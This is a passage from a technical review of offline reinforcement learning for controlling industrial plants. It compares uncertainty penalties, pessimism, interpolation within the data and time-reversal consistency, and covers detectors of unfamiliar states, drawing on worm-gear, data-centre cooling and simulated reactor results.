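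Feng's policy ran on a production line for worm gears, which are parts of car steering systems. The line's data consisted of 19,760 records, each with three measurements of the surroundings, four machine settings and seven quality measurements. Operators had previously chosen the settings from experience. After deployment, the share of gears that passed inspection increased by 9%. Such results from real factories are rare, but each gear is a separate decision, so a poor setting spoils one gear without pushing the next into unfamiliar conditions. Feng couldn't run the competing methods on the line, so the increase doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

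Feng recorded 300 runs of 100 steps on the Industrial Benchmark under a controller that kept velocity and gain in a medium range, and another 300 with random actions for comparison.

| Policy | Trained on safe records | Trained on random records |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded controller | −216.3 | −247.0 |
| No uncertainty penalty | −436.3 | −254.2 |
| Penalty on disagreement only | −344.4 | −258.4 |
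| Penalty on spread only | −222.8 | −239.0 |
| Feng's combined penalty | −201.1 | −207.3 |

Without a penalty, the policy trained on safe records was twice as costly as the controller that produced them. With Feng's penalty, it did 7% better than that controller, though this gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across runs. Omitting the penalty did little harm when the policy was trained on random records. For a plant with narrow records, the main benefit of the penalty was avoiding a much worse controller.

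### Lowering the critic

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), as Gao and colleagues describe it, penalises the critic during training for high estimates of actions outside the data, which makes the policy less likely to choose them. Related methods train several critics and use the lowest estimate.

In the earlier example of 100 actions, the critic's large errors almost always gave one of the ten unrecorded actions the highest estimate. Lowering all ten estimates by 30 makes this happen less than 1% of the time. But if one of the ten is truly better than the rest by 20, the policy then chooses it only about 11% of the time.

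The amount of lowering is again hard to choose. Swazinna and colleagues report that, on the Industrial Benchmark, CQL was the best earlier method for the optimised controller's data with 80% random actions. But it scored −292 on the bad controller's data with 20% random actions, where MOOSE and two other model-based methods scored between −110 and −130.

### What pessimism guarantees

These methods share the idea of pessimism, and its theory explains what they can promise. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, describe the standard form. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all plants that are consistent with the records, and let $J(\pi,m)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ on plant $m$. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the worst case, $\min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m)$. If the real plant $m^*$ belongs to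 the set, then for every other policy $\pi$

$$J(\hat\pi,m^*)\ \ge\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\hat\pi,m)\ \ge\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m).$$

The real return can't be below the worst case, and $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case by construction.

This is useful only if the right-hand side is high. The right-hand side is close to the true return of $\pi$ when the data cover the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, because all plants in the set then behave almost alike there. The bound on the model's error for a combination of state and action is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records of it, so four times as many records halve the bound, and a combination with no records has no bound. Pessimism therefore guarantees a policy about as good as the best one the data cover, even if the data don't cover every possible policy. It doesn't guarantee finding a better policy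 outside the data.

The two plants that produce identical records illustrate this. Under the policy $u=-kx$, the recorded value $k=0.7$ is the only one that is stable whatever the unknown effect $b$ of the action, so pessimism leads to imitating the recorded controller. If engineers know that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 1, the value with the best worst case is $k\approx1.37$. Deviations then shrink to at most a sixth of their size at every step, compared with half under the recorded controller. Pessimism allows this improvement only because knowledge from outside the records has ruled out the worst possibilities.

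### Penalties at states outside the data

The guarantee holds only if the real plant is in the set of models, but practical methods replace that set with a few trained networks, which also extrapolate beyond the recorded data. For the invented reactor at 370 K, if all the networks extrapolate in a straight line, their predictions of the heat release could differ by as little as 0.3 while each is more than 4 too low. A penalty on disagreement would then be small, and planning for the worst of these models would hardly differ from planning for the average.

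Feng measured a related failure on the worm-gear data by replacing some of the seven inputs with random values. Disagreement between the networks rose until about three inputs were random and then fell, so by this measure the most heavily randomized inputs appeared closer to the recorded data than moderately randomized ones. The overall spread of outcomes kept growing as more inputs were randomized, so Feng uses both measures. The spread alone did not cleanly separate recorded inputs from those where only the machine settings were random.

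A behaviour model has the same weakness. At 370 K, the distance penalty compares the policy's coolant temperature with one that no operator ever chose, so the penalty depends on how $\hat\beta$ extrapolates. The width of the permitted zone also depends on an extrapolated standard deviation. If $\sigma$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4 outside the data, the zone doubles in width where it should be narrow.

Small permitted deviations can add up to take the plant outside the recorded data. Suppose a settled controller leaves gain almost unchanged, and its actions have a standard deviation of 0.2. An action of 0.23 is permitted under a threshold of 0.5 and raises gain by 2.3 units, so nine such actions take gain from 50 to beyond 70. If the behaviour model keeps predicting a mean near zero as gain rises, the policy incurs no penalty at any step.

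Swazinna and colleagues found that LION's policy at $\lambda=0$ could diverge from what the real controller had done. The policy followed the behaviour model during simulated runs, but those runs reached states that were not in the dataset. They had to add a second penalty that compares the policy with the recorded actions. This penalty, which they apply only at $\lambda=0$, fixes imitation at recorded states but has no effect at unrecorded ones.

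MOOSE is less exposed to this problem because it penalises unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, but it still depends on its autoencoder to recognise them. In *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder used as a behaviour model overestimated the likelihood of deliberately disturbed actions on data from a simulated walking robot. The resulting policies did clearly worse than those trained with a normal distribution as the behaviour model. MOOSE uses its autoencoder slightly differently, but the same kind of error would weaken its penalty.

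### Close to past operation but unsafe

Even with a perfect measure of closeness, an action can be close to the recorded data and still be unsafe. The tank at 66 °C that is warming by 3 °C per minute can stay below 70 °C only if full cooling starts at once. If cooling runs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operators, who rarely met this situation, used 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, full cooling is eight standard deviations from the recorded mean. All the penalties on unlikely actions therefore discourage full cooling, but they don't discourage a setting of 0.2, which lets the tank exceed 70 °C.

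The opposite error occurs when the records contain doomed states, such as those from a run that an emergency shutdown ended just in time. Because those states and actions are in the data, a policy that revisits them incurs little penalty. The penalties reduce the risk of unknown consequences, but none of them includes the 70 °C limit. An engineer who wants the policy to respect a known limit has to add it separately.

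*NeoRL-2* includes a similar test, in which a simulated robot has to run as fast as possible within a safety limit. The recorded data contain no violations, and a violation ends the run with a large negative score. None of the nine methods that Gao and colleagues tested matched the recorded policy's score of 73.6. CQL came closest with 71.2, and plain imitation scored 70.2. The score combines speed and safety, so it doesn't show how often each policy broke the limit.

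### Do these methods improve on the old controller?

The results on the other *NeoRL-2* tasks add to a broader complaint that offline methods gain too little to be worth using. Gao and colleagues built seven simulated tasks with features they had encountered in practice, such as delays and data from a single fixed controller. Most datasets have 100,000 steps, but the nuclear fusion dataset has only 2,000. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a strong policy trained directly in the simulator gets 100.

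The table compares the recorded policy with TD3+BC, CQL, MOPO and a method from 2026. TD3+BC trains a critic and penalises the policy for choosing actions far from the recorded ones. CQL lowers the critic's value estimates for actions outside the data, and MOPO subtracts an estimate of its learned model's uncertainty from the reward.

| Task | Recorded policy | TD3+BC | CQL | MOPO | ACPO (2026) |
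|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 82.0 | 81.1 | −26.3 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose | 73.9 | 74.2 | 11.0 | 34.6 | 94.9 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 79.7 | 74.3 | −27.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopping robot | 28.7 | 29.5 | 33.0 | 32.5 | 33.7 |
| Masses on springs | 56.6 | 60.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 74.9 |
| Nuclear fusion | 48.8 | 54.6 | 55.9 | −11.6 | 61.8 |
| Safe running robot | 73.6 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 23.7 | 67.1 |

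Gao and colleagues tested nine methods in 2025, and none beat the recorded policy by five points on more than half of the tasks. They chose each method's settings by its score in the simulator, which favored the methods.

Excessive caution explains only some of this. It is a good explanation for TD3+BC, whose scores stay within 13 points of the recorded policy's, but MOPO's failures look different. On the pipeline, MOPO averaged −26 with a standard error of 93 over three training runs, so at least one run went badly wrong. A policy that merely stayed too close to the records would have scored near 69. MOPO's penalty was more likely too weak or misplaced than too strong.

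ACPO, the method of Han and colleagues, keeps the policy close to the data by requiring its actions to reach a minimum average log-likelihood under the behaviour model, instead of using a fixed trade-off. The multiplier on this constraint rises when the policy falls short of the minimum and drops when the policy exceeds it. In most runs, the multiplier rose early, while the critic was still inaccurate, and later declined. ACPO beats the recorded policy by at least nine points on five of the seven tasks.

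Replacing the trade-off with a requirement partly answers the objection of Najib and colleagues. But the requirement applies on average over the recorded states, so a policy can still take very unlikely actions in a few of them if it behaves typically in the rest. ACPO also scored below the recorded policy on the safe-running task.

### The case against pessimism

Ni and colleagues argue for dropping the worst case altogether and taking a Bayesian approach, which maximises the average return over the plants that fit the data. Their simplest example is a choice between two slot machines. The recorded data covers only the first, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic policy plays that machine for ever. The Bayesian policy tries the second machine, keeps track of the results and then plays whichever is better. If ten tries are enough to tell, the trial loses four payouts on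 average when the second machine pays 10% of the time, while switching gains an average of 40 payouts over 100 plays when it pays 90%.

NEUBAY, developed for realistic tasks, uses 100 dynamics models and no uncertainty penalty. Its simulated runs often last 64 to 512 steps, much longer than is usual. Longer runs give less weight to the critic's estimate at the end of the run. With a discount of 0.99, that weight is 95% after five steps but only 13% after 200. NEUBAY still limits how far a run can stray from the recorded data by stopping it once the models disagree more than they do anywhere in that data.

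On 33 datasets of robot tasks, NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven. How well it did depended on the data:

| Type of data | Datasets where NEUBAY was among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

The strongest evidence for pessimism is that plant records mostly resemble the last group. Restoring a penalty helped on some of these datasets, and on one from a hopping robot it raised the score from 54 to 106. But across the 12 main walking and running tasks, a small penalty made no difference to the average score and a large one reduced it from 80 to 57, so the results also support the complaint about too much caution.

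The slot-machine example also leaves out the irreversible failures that make plants difficult to control. A losing play has no effect on the next one, but a single trial of warm coolant can start a runaway that no later action stops. A Bayesian policy would account for that risk if some of its models predicted the runaway. Models trained only on calm operation may all fail to predict it, in which case averaging them would not reveal the risk.

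Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a narrower argument about policies that keep learning after deployment. If offline training gives an action almost no probability, the policy can hardly rediscover it through later experience, even if it would have been good. They want offline training to keep such actions available and to produce policies that use memory, explore and correct their own mistakes, and they add that such a policy can still be risk-averse. The argument is stronger where an operator expects to retrain the policy regularly, and it doesn't apply to a controller that the plant owner wants to approve once and leave unchanged.

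Both sides rely on comparisons that a plant engineer can't repeat. The published scores for NEUBAY, like those for the methods in *NeoRL-2*, come from settings chosen by testing in the true simulator. An engineer with only the records has to guess how much caution is right. Too much caution leaves the plant running about as well as before, but too little doubled its cost in Feng's test on safe records.

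## When a step beyond the data can be justified

A plant's records omit many harmless combinations of state and action along with the dangerous ones, so a policy that avoids every unrecorded combination also avoids harmless ones. Several researchers have therefore looked for unrecorded combinations where a learned function can still be trusted, some using the geometry of the data and others using physical knowledge of the plant.

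### Gaps inside the data

Suppose a tank makes one product at 50 to 52 °C and another at 60 to 62 °C, and the log leaves out the changeovers. A temperature of 56 °C is not in the recorded region, but it is the average of 51 and 61 °C, which are. The convex hull of a dataset contains all such weighted averages,

$$x=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1,$$

where each $x_i$ is a recorded combination of state and action. A prediction inside the hull is interpolation, and one outside it is extrapolation. For this tank the hull runs from 50 to 62 °C without a break, while the recorded region consists of two short stretches at its ends.

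Under feedback control, the convex hull of the data may contain only one action for each state. In the example of two plants with the same records, every record lies on one line, and so does every weighted average of them. Any other action in the same state is therefore extrapolation, however small the change.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, studied how well critics interpolate. In their simplest test, a walker on a line from −10 to 10 moves by at most 1 per step and earns $1-(s'-10)^2/400$ for arriving at position $s'$. They trained critics on differently shaped datasets of 200 transitions each and compared the critics' estimates with simulated returns. Errors tended to be low inside or near the convex hull of the data and higher further out.

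Their theorem explains part of this. Let $x_{\text{near}}$ be the recorded point nearest to $x$, $d$ the distance between them, and $m$ the smaller of their distances from the origin. The critic's estimates then satisfy

$$\big|\hat Q(x)-\hat Q(x_{\text{near}})\big|\ \le\ C\left(\sqrt{m\,d}+2d\right)$$

for some constant $C$. Inside the hull, $d$ can't exceed the largest distance between two recorded points, while outside it $d$ has no such ceiling. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of the same idealised networks, two layers deep and infinitely wide, for which Xu and colleagues proved straight-line extrapolation.

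The bound depends on the distance to the nearest record, and the hull matters only because it limits that distance. In the tank, 56 °C is inside the hull but 4 °C from the nearest record, while 63 °C is outside but only 1 °C away. If 10 °C is one unit and $m=1$, the bound is $1.43C$ at 56 °C and $0.52C$ at 63 °C. The theorem limits only how much the critic's estimate can change. The true value may change much faster, although it didn't in the walking test, because the reward there was a smooth curve.

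### Measuring distance from all recorded actions

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a method called DOGE. It trains a distance function $g(s,\hat a)$ by drawing random actions $\hat a$ and predicting how far each lies from the action recorded in state $s$. With enough data, $g$ becomes the average distance from $\hat a$ to all the actions the operators took in that state. The policy then maximises the critic's estimate under a constraint,

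$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\hat Q(s,\pi(s))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[g(s,\pi(s))\big]\le G,$$

where $G$ is the average of $g$ over the recorded actions.

Suppose that in one state the operators opened a valve to 20% half the time and to 80% the other half. The average distance from 20% to the recorded settings is 30 points, because half of them are 0 points away and half are 60. The average is also 30 points for any other setting up to 80%, including 50%, but it rises to 40 at 10%. With $G=30$, DOGE treats all settings from 20% to 80% as equally acceptable, whereas a penalty based on how often operators chose a setting would discourage 50%.

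This freedom comes from variety in the operators' actions. If a controller always takes the same action in a given state, both $g$ and $G$ are zero for the recorded actions, and the policy can only imitate the controller. In practice, the network doesn't fully separate neighbouring states, so the policy can still differ slightly from the recorded actions.

Li and colleagues tested DOGE on gaps in the data using a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. They removed the data from two small areas on the only route to the goal, which made up about a tenth of the dataset. The table shows scores before and after the removal. IQL learns its values only from recorded actions. "Play" and "diverse" are two datasets for the same maze.

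| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 65.2 → 10.7 | 70.4 → 10.2 | 80.6 → 33.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 54.0 → 8.5 | 74.6 → 7.6 | 77.6 → 40.2 |
| Large, play | 18.8 → 0 | 43.5 → 1.0 | 48.2 → 22.4 |
| Large, diverse | 31.6 → 0 | 45.6 → 5.2 | 36.4 → 14.6 |

DOGE lost about half of its score, and the other two lost at least 84% of theirs. But DOGE's results varied widely between training runs. On the medium maze with diverse data, its mean score was 40 points, with a standard deviation of 33.

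A second maze experiment had a similar outcome. In *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ada, Oztop and Ugur (2023) trained a policy network to also reconstruct its input state, so that its output would still depend on the state in unfamiliar places. Their maze dataset was missing three circular areas, one of them around the goal. Their best version scored 35 with a standard deviation of 28, compared with 13 for the same kind of policy without reconstruction. Both kinds scored around 190 to 200 with complete data, so the missing data cut even the better one's score by more than four-fifths.

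In both mazes, the areas missing from the data were ordinary floor. When the policies succeeded, they did so by treating the gap like its surroundings. If the gap had contained a pit, treating it the same way would have led the robot into the pit, and the dataset would have been identical, because it excluded the gap.

### Copying values to nearby actions

Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, go slightly beyond the hull. Their method, SQOG, adds random noise $\eta$ to each recorded action and trains the critic to give the altered action about the same value as the original, by adding the term

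$$\beta\big(\hat Q(s,a+\eta)-\hat Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

to its training loss. The second estimate stays fixed during each update, so the recorded action sets the value and the unrecorded one follows it.

On a simulated double pendulum, TD3+BC estimated the values of unrecorded actions poorly, while SQOG's estimates were usually close to the true values. Across 12 robot datasets, SQOG had an average score of 70.7, compared with 64.1 for DOGE. The comparison supports the criticism that offline methods can be too cautious, at least for robots whose rewards change gradually.

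Yao and colleagues also prove two "safety guarantees" for the hull and its neighbourhood. The critic's estimates there stay within a bounded distance of its estimates for recorded actions, and small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. Both guarantees concern only the learned critic. The second assumes that the critic is continuous, and any continuous function on a closed, bounded region has this property, even one that assigns a high value to a runaway reactor. Yao and colleagues leave actions far outside the data as an open problem.

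How far the copying reaches depends on the noise. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1, and Yao and colleagues clip the noise at 0.5, a quarter of the range. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, a quarter of the coolant's 120 K range is 30 K, so the critic would learn that coolant at up to 374 K is about as good as the recorded 344 K. SQOG separately penalises the policy for moving away from the recorded actions, which would limit the harm. An engineer could also choose less noise, but couldn't tell from the reactor's records how much less would be safe.

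### Hazards at the edge and in the gaps

The main objection to all these methods is that a safety limit usually lies at the edge of the data or beyond it. If a tank's records stop at 62 °C and its limit is 70 °C, any prediction between those temperatures is extrapolation. In the bounded dataset of Najib and colleagues, every steering variable stays between 30 and 70, so the convex hull of the data may fill gaps between the recorded runs but can't extend outside those bounds.

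Actions inside the convex hull of the data can also be unsafe. Suppose operators run a large fan at 40% or 70% speed and never in between, because at 55% the fan vibrates badly enough to crack its mounting. A critic that interpolates smoothly would rate 55% somewhere between two good settings. The data would look the same if operators had simply never needed the intermediate speeds.

Interpolation between safe states works if the feasible region is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two feasible states is also feasible. For example, the tank with one-minute cooling steps can stay below 70 °C starting from 69 °C with a rise of 2 °C per minute, or from 64 °C with a rise of 4 °C per minute. The midpoint is 66.5 °C with a rise of 3 °C per minute, and full cooling from there limits the peak to 69.5 °C. An engineer who knows the region is convex can be confident that states between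 known feasible ones are feasible too, although the policy still has to choose the right action in them. The fan's safe speeds don't form a convex region, and an engineer needs physics or experience to know which case applies.

### Physical knowledge in a server room

Physical knowledge can also be built into the learned model. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built such a model for two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow cold air towards the servers. Every five minutes the policy sets each unit's fan speed and the opening of its cold-water valve, so 11 units have 22 settings.

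The records covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 samples) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). Conventional PID controllers ran the units throughout, and staff rarely changed their temperature setpoints, so fan speeds and valve openings varied little.

The researchers wrote the temperature limit into the reward in advance. For each sensor in a cold aisle, where the servers draw in air, the reward subtracts a penalty proportional to $\ln(1+e^{T-25})$, with $T$ in °C. This logarithm is 0.31 at 24 °C, 0.69 at the 25 °C limit and 3.05 at 28 °C, so the penalty starts below the limit. Other terms penalize water use and the cube of each fan's speed. Fan power grows with that cube, so a fan running 10% slower uses 27% less power.

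One dynamics model for room cooling contains a graph of the room. Its nodes are sensors and cooling units, and its links join neighbouring sensors to each other and each sensor to the units near it. At each layer, the network updates a node using information from linked nodes only. The graph therefore builds in the fact that a unit at one end of the room has little direct effect on a sensor at the other, which an ordinary network would have to learn from narrow data. The model's prediction errors were much smaller with the graph, especially over several steps.

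### A consistency check in both directions of time

The second piece of physics is time-reversal symmetry. A film of a frictionless pendulum looks equally plausible when it runs backwards, because the same laws permit both motions. Zhan and colleagues took their version of this idea from Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Look Beneath the Surface*. An encoder first turns the state and action into compact representations $z_s$ and $z_a$. A forward network $f$ predicts how $z_s$ will change in the next step. A reverse network $g$ receives the next state and the same action, and predicts the change that leads back. (This $g$ is unrelated to DOGE's distance function.) Training penalises

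$$\ell(z_s,z_a)=\big\|f(z_s,z_a)+g\big(z_s+f(z_s,z_a),\,z_a\big)\big\|^2,$$

which is zero if a step forward followed by a step back returns to the starting point.

Heat flow doesn't have true time-reversal symmetry. Suppose a stream of air at 20 °C brings an idle server 10% closer to 20 °C at each step, so that it cools from 30 to 29 °C. In reverse, the server would warm up in colder air with no source of heat, which never happens. Friction breaks the symmetry in the same way.

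The loss can still be zero, because it requires only that the next state and the action together determine the previous state, which is a much weaker condition than the symmetry. The forward change is $-0.1(T-20)$, which is −1 at 30 °C. The reverse network only has to return $(T'-20)/9$, which is +1 at 29 °C. It doesn't have to describe a process that could occur. Cheng and colleagues chose the weaker condition, which they call almost universal, because friction and irreversible actions can break the symmetry.

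A reverse model cannot always recover the previous state. On the Industrial Benchmark, a full upward move takes gain to the hard stop at 100 from either 92 or 97, so no reverse model can determine the starting value. Recovery is also difficult when a process retains almost no information about its earlier state. If 90% of a temperature difference disappears in one step, an error of 0.1 °C in the next state becomes an error of 1 °C in the reconstructed one.

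Almost every plant is reversible in this sense, so reversibility does little to distinguish one plant from another. The two plants with identical records, $x'=1.2x+u$ and $x'=0.85x+0.5u$, are both perfectly reversible, so the loss doesn't separate them. It probably helps by keeping the two networks consistent with each other, which makes them less likely to fit noise. Cheng and colleagues also use the loss to test reliability, because they expect the two networks to be inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs. This test can miss an error that both networks share. For the invented reactor, a straight-line forward model and its exact reverse remain consistent at 370 K, where they give less than half of the true heat release.

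Experiments with true time-reversal symmetry give mixed results. In *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning*, Barkley, Zhang and Fridovich-Keil (2023) trained learners by trial and error in simulation and added a reversed copy of every transition, with the states swapped and the velocities negated. On a frictionless task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the learner needed 50% fewer steps. With friction at 2,000 times its normal value, it still needed 37% fewer, possibly because it saw only images and could not judge speed accurately enough to detect the energy lost to friction. A simulated walking robot took twice as long to learn to stand and never learned to run, because its feet must strike the ground and the reversed impacts are impossible. Barkley and colleagues do not yet have a theory of when the false transitions do harm.

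The weaker condition has helped a policy go beyond the edge of its data. Cheng and colleagues removed every sample in which a simulated walking robot moved faster than a fifth of the maximum recorded speed. The policy trained on the remaining data walked at speeds absent from it, while CQL, IQL and TD3+BC did much worse. This is stronger evidence than success in filling a gap within the data, because high speeds lie outside the hull. But if the cut-off had been a safety limit, the policy would have violated it. The method made unfamiliar speeds easier to reach but used no information about whether they were allowed.

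### More than 2,000 hours of operation

For the server rooms, Zhan and colleagues trained the policy to maximise the average over the records of

$$\lambda\,\hat Q(z)-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2-\ell(z),$$

where $z$ is the encoded form of the state and the policy's action, and $\lambda$ scales the critic's estimate. The second term keeps the policy near the recorded action $a$, as TD3+BC does. The third discourages actions for which the forward and reverse networks disagree. The policy therefore had some freedom to leave the data but was still tied to past operation. The control system also averaged each action with the previous four, so a sudden change took 20 minutes to have its full effect.

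The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to run four cooling units per room, then six, and finally all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers'.

| Control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Policy on 4 units | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Policy on 6 units | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| Policy on all units | 3.40% | 4.85% |

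These figures amount to an improvement of 14 to 21%. In room B, the cooling units' power fell from 37 to 30 kW, with the servers drawing about 620 kW in both periods. The policy generally slowed the fans and opened the valves slightly further.

The PID figures come from May and the figures for all units come from late October and November, so the season could have contributed to the gain. It is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the percentage also dropped in a further test when the policy took over during a two-day period of steady server load, and in another test it was lower during two weeks under the policy than during the next two weeks under PID. The percentage excludes the chillers that supply the cold water, but the temperature of that water and the speed of its pumps barely changed.

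The researchers observed no violation of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours during 2024. Few tests of offline reinforcement learning on real plants have produced results of this length. But if violations occur at random at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible with a rate of one every 670 hours, or 13 a year. The PID controllers also kept the cold aisles below 25 °C in the fortnight's comparison, so the policy only matched their record there.

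Because failed experiments are unacceptable at a commercial site, Zhan and colleagues compared methods on a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They set a stricter limit of 22 °C and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads. Their policy kept the cold aisle within the limit. CQL and CCA, an older method without protection against unrecorded actions, saved energy but let the aisle exceed the limit. CQL's protection against unrecorded actions did not prevent this, because a recorded action can still be too weak to keep the aisle cool.

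In another trial on the testbed, a version without the consistency loss saved much less energy at both low and high load. This is evidence that the loss improves efficiency. It is weaker evidence that the loss improves safety, because the closeness penalty, the temperature term in the reward and the averaging of actions could all have helped keep the aisles cool.

Because the cold aisles stayed below their limit, the experiments didn't test the policy above it. If several units failed and an aisle reached 28 °C, the reward formula would still be correct, but the policy doesn't use it during operation. Its response would depend on how the networks extrapolate from whatever warm periods the records contain. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty in the reward may not ensure safety under special conditions, and that they tested only one commercial site. Researchers could learn more by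 starting the policy on the testbed at 23 or 24 °C and seeing whether it brings the temperature back down. Those temperatures are above the testbed's limit but within the 25 °C that commercial rooms allow.

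## Detecting unfamiliar states and actions during operation

The plant may reach states that the training records don't cover, however carefully engineers train the policy. At every control step, a detector scores how unfamiliar the current state and action are. The control system can raise an alarm when the score is high, or use the score to choose the next action. The usual scores measure unfamiliarity only indirectly, and they don't measure danger.

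### Distance, reconstruction error, disagreement and deviation

The most direct score of unfamiliarity is the distance to the records, or the density of records nearby. Chan and colleagues use the average distance from the current state and action to their ten nearest records. The result depends on how engineers scale the variables. In the polymer reactor, a coolant change of 5 K exceeds the recorded span of 4.3 K but is only about 4% of the actuator's range. Density estimates also become less reliable as the number of variables grows.

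An autoencoder scores a state by its reconstruction error, which is low wherever the learned compression works. In the invented reactor's records, the tank and coolant temperatures always add up to 674 K, because the controller lowered the coolant by 1 K for every 1 K the tank warmed. A linear autoencoder that compresses each pair of temperatures into one number learns the line these pairs lie on. Its reconstruction error is above zero for a tank at 344 K with coolant at 334 K, which is off the line. But it perfectly reconstructs a tank at 370 K with coolant at 304 K, even though that tank is 26 K hotter than any in the records.

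Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders always reconstruct some points with low error at any distance from the data. They found similar regions in ReLU autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7 had an error of 0.014 on an artificial image that resembled none of them, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. In some cases the flaw appeared or disappeared when the random seed changed, or from one pass through the data to the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these points, for example by decoding many compressed codes and looking for outputs that are far from the data but have a low error.

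Disagreement among several models, which some training penalties also use, is a proxy for lack of data, but *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that calculating it involves no comparison with the training inputs. Models of the same type can agree on a wrong answer, as straight-line networks do for the invented reactor at 370 K. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves for two idealised cases that the training procedure determines the disagreement. In one, a linear model with more parameters than records, the disagreement is left over from the random starting weights, so doubling the spread of those weights doubles the spread of the predictions, even with the same training data.

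The disagreement score is also least informative when actions are unfamiliar, which is when engineers need it most. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), its correlation with prediction error was 0.68 when a familiar policy chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random.

The predicted standard deviation of a Gaussian process depends on the distance to the recorded data, but it is only as reliable as the kernel. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared methods on a turbulence model and found that an exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates outside the training range. An ensemble of networks came second but was overconfident at the border of the data, where a drifting plant first enters unfamiliar states.

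Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that better uncertainty estimates don't necessarily make a better detector, because a model can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. They studied detectors based on supervised models, but the distinction between uncertainty and unfamiliarity also matters for plants, where a noisy sensor can make a familiar state hard to predict.

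### HOFLON

HOFLON, the method of Durkin and colleagues, uses a detector to choose every action. Its critic is an XGBoost model with 1,600 trees, fitted to the returns in the records. An autoencoder trained on the same states and actions supplies a reconstruction error $\phi$. At each step, HOFLON applies the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\hat Q(s_k,e_k,I_k,a)-\lambda_1\,\phi(s_k,a)-\lambda_2\,\|a-a_{k-1}\|^2\Big],$$

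where $e_k$ holds the current errors from the targets and $I_k$ their running sums. The last term discourages sudden changes. Three numerical solvers search for the best action, which takes about a quarter of a second for the reactor.

The critic estimates each action's return as if the old controllers took over afterwards, but HOFLON chooses again at every step, so it can combine good actions from different start-ups. In 100 simulated start-ups of the polymer reactor, HOFLON's average return exceeded that of the best recorded start-up, and it also outperformed IQL.

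The second test was a grade change on a simulated paper machine. The controller had to raise the weight of the paper from 64 to 102 g/m² and its ash content from 7% to 17%, while keeping moisture at 9%. It could adjust the flows of stock and filler, the steam pressure and the machine speed. HOFLON tracked ash and moisture substantially better, but its error in weight was slightly larger. Durkin and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the weighting they chose.

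The paper machine's simulator is a linear model, so its response stays proportional to the action however far the action lies outside the records, and nothing like a thermal runaway can happen in it. These comparisons also don't separate the autoencoder's effect from the critic's.

### A penalty that decides near-ties

Chan and colleagues removed the autoencoder to measure its effect. They trained five critics that differed only in their random seed and ran each with three sequences of measurement noise, for a total of 15 start-ups. They counted a start-up as a failure if its total reward was below 6,000.

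None of the 15 start-ups failed with the penalty, but four failed without it, with peak temperatures of up to 375 K. Three of the four failures came from the same critic, so they are weaker evidence than four independent failures would be. The temperatures also suggest that the penalty helps, since they exceeded 360 K in eight start-ups without it and in only one with it.

This is surprising because the penalty is so small. At one recorded state, it varied by only 0.024 return units over all possible actions, while the critic's estimate varied by 247. The penalty could not correct even a one-unit overestimate of an unfamiliar action's return.

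This is probably because the critic's trees give the same estimate to every action within a cell. If coolant temperatures of 343 K and 349 K fall into the same cell, for example, the critic's estimates for them are equal, so a penalty difference of 0.001 is enough to select the more familiar one. Each choice also changes the next state, and runs with and without the penalty differed from the first action onwards.

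The detector helped choose between actions that otherwise scored about the same, but did little to keep the plant within the data. Chan and colleagues count a step as outside the data if its distance to the ten nearest records exceeds the 99th percentile of that distance in held-out runs. By this measure, HOFLON was outside the data for 35% of the first 20 hours in the median run. Multiplying the penalty by 10,000 reduced this to 22% and raised the lowest return from 12,411 to 13,013.

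### A critic with its own uncertainty

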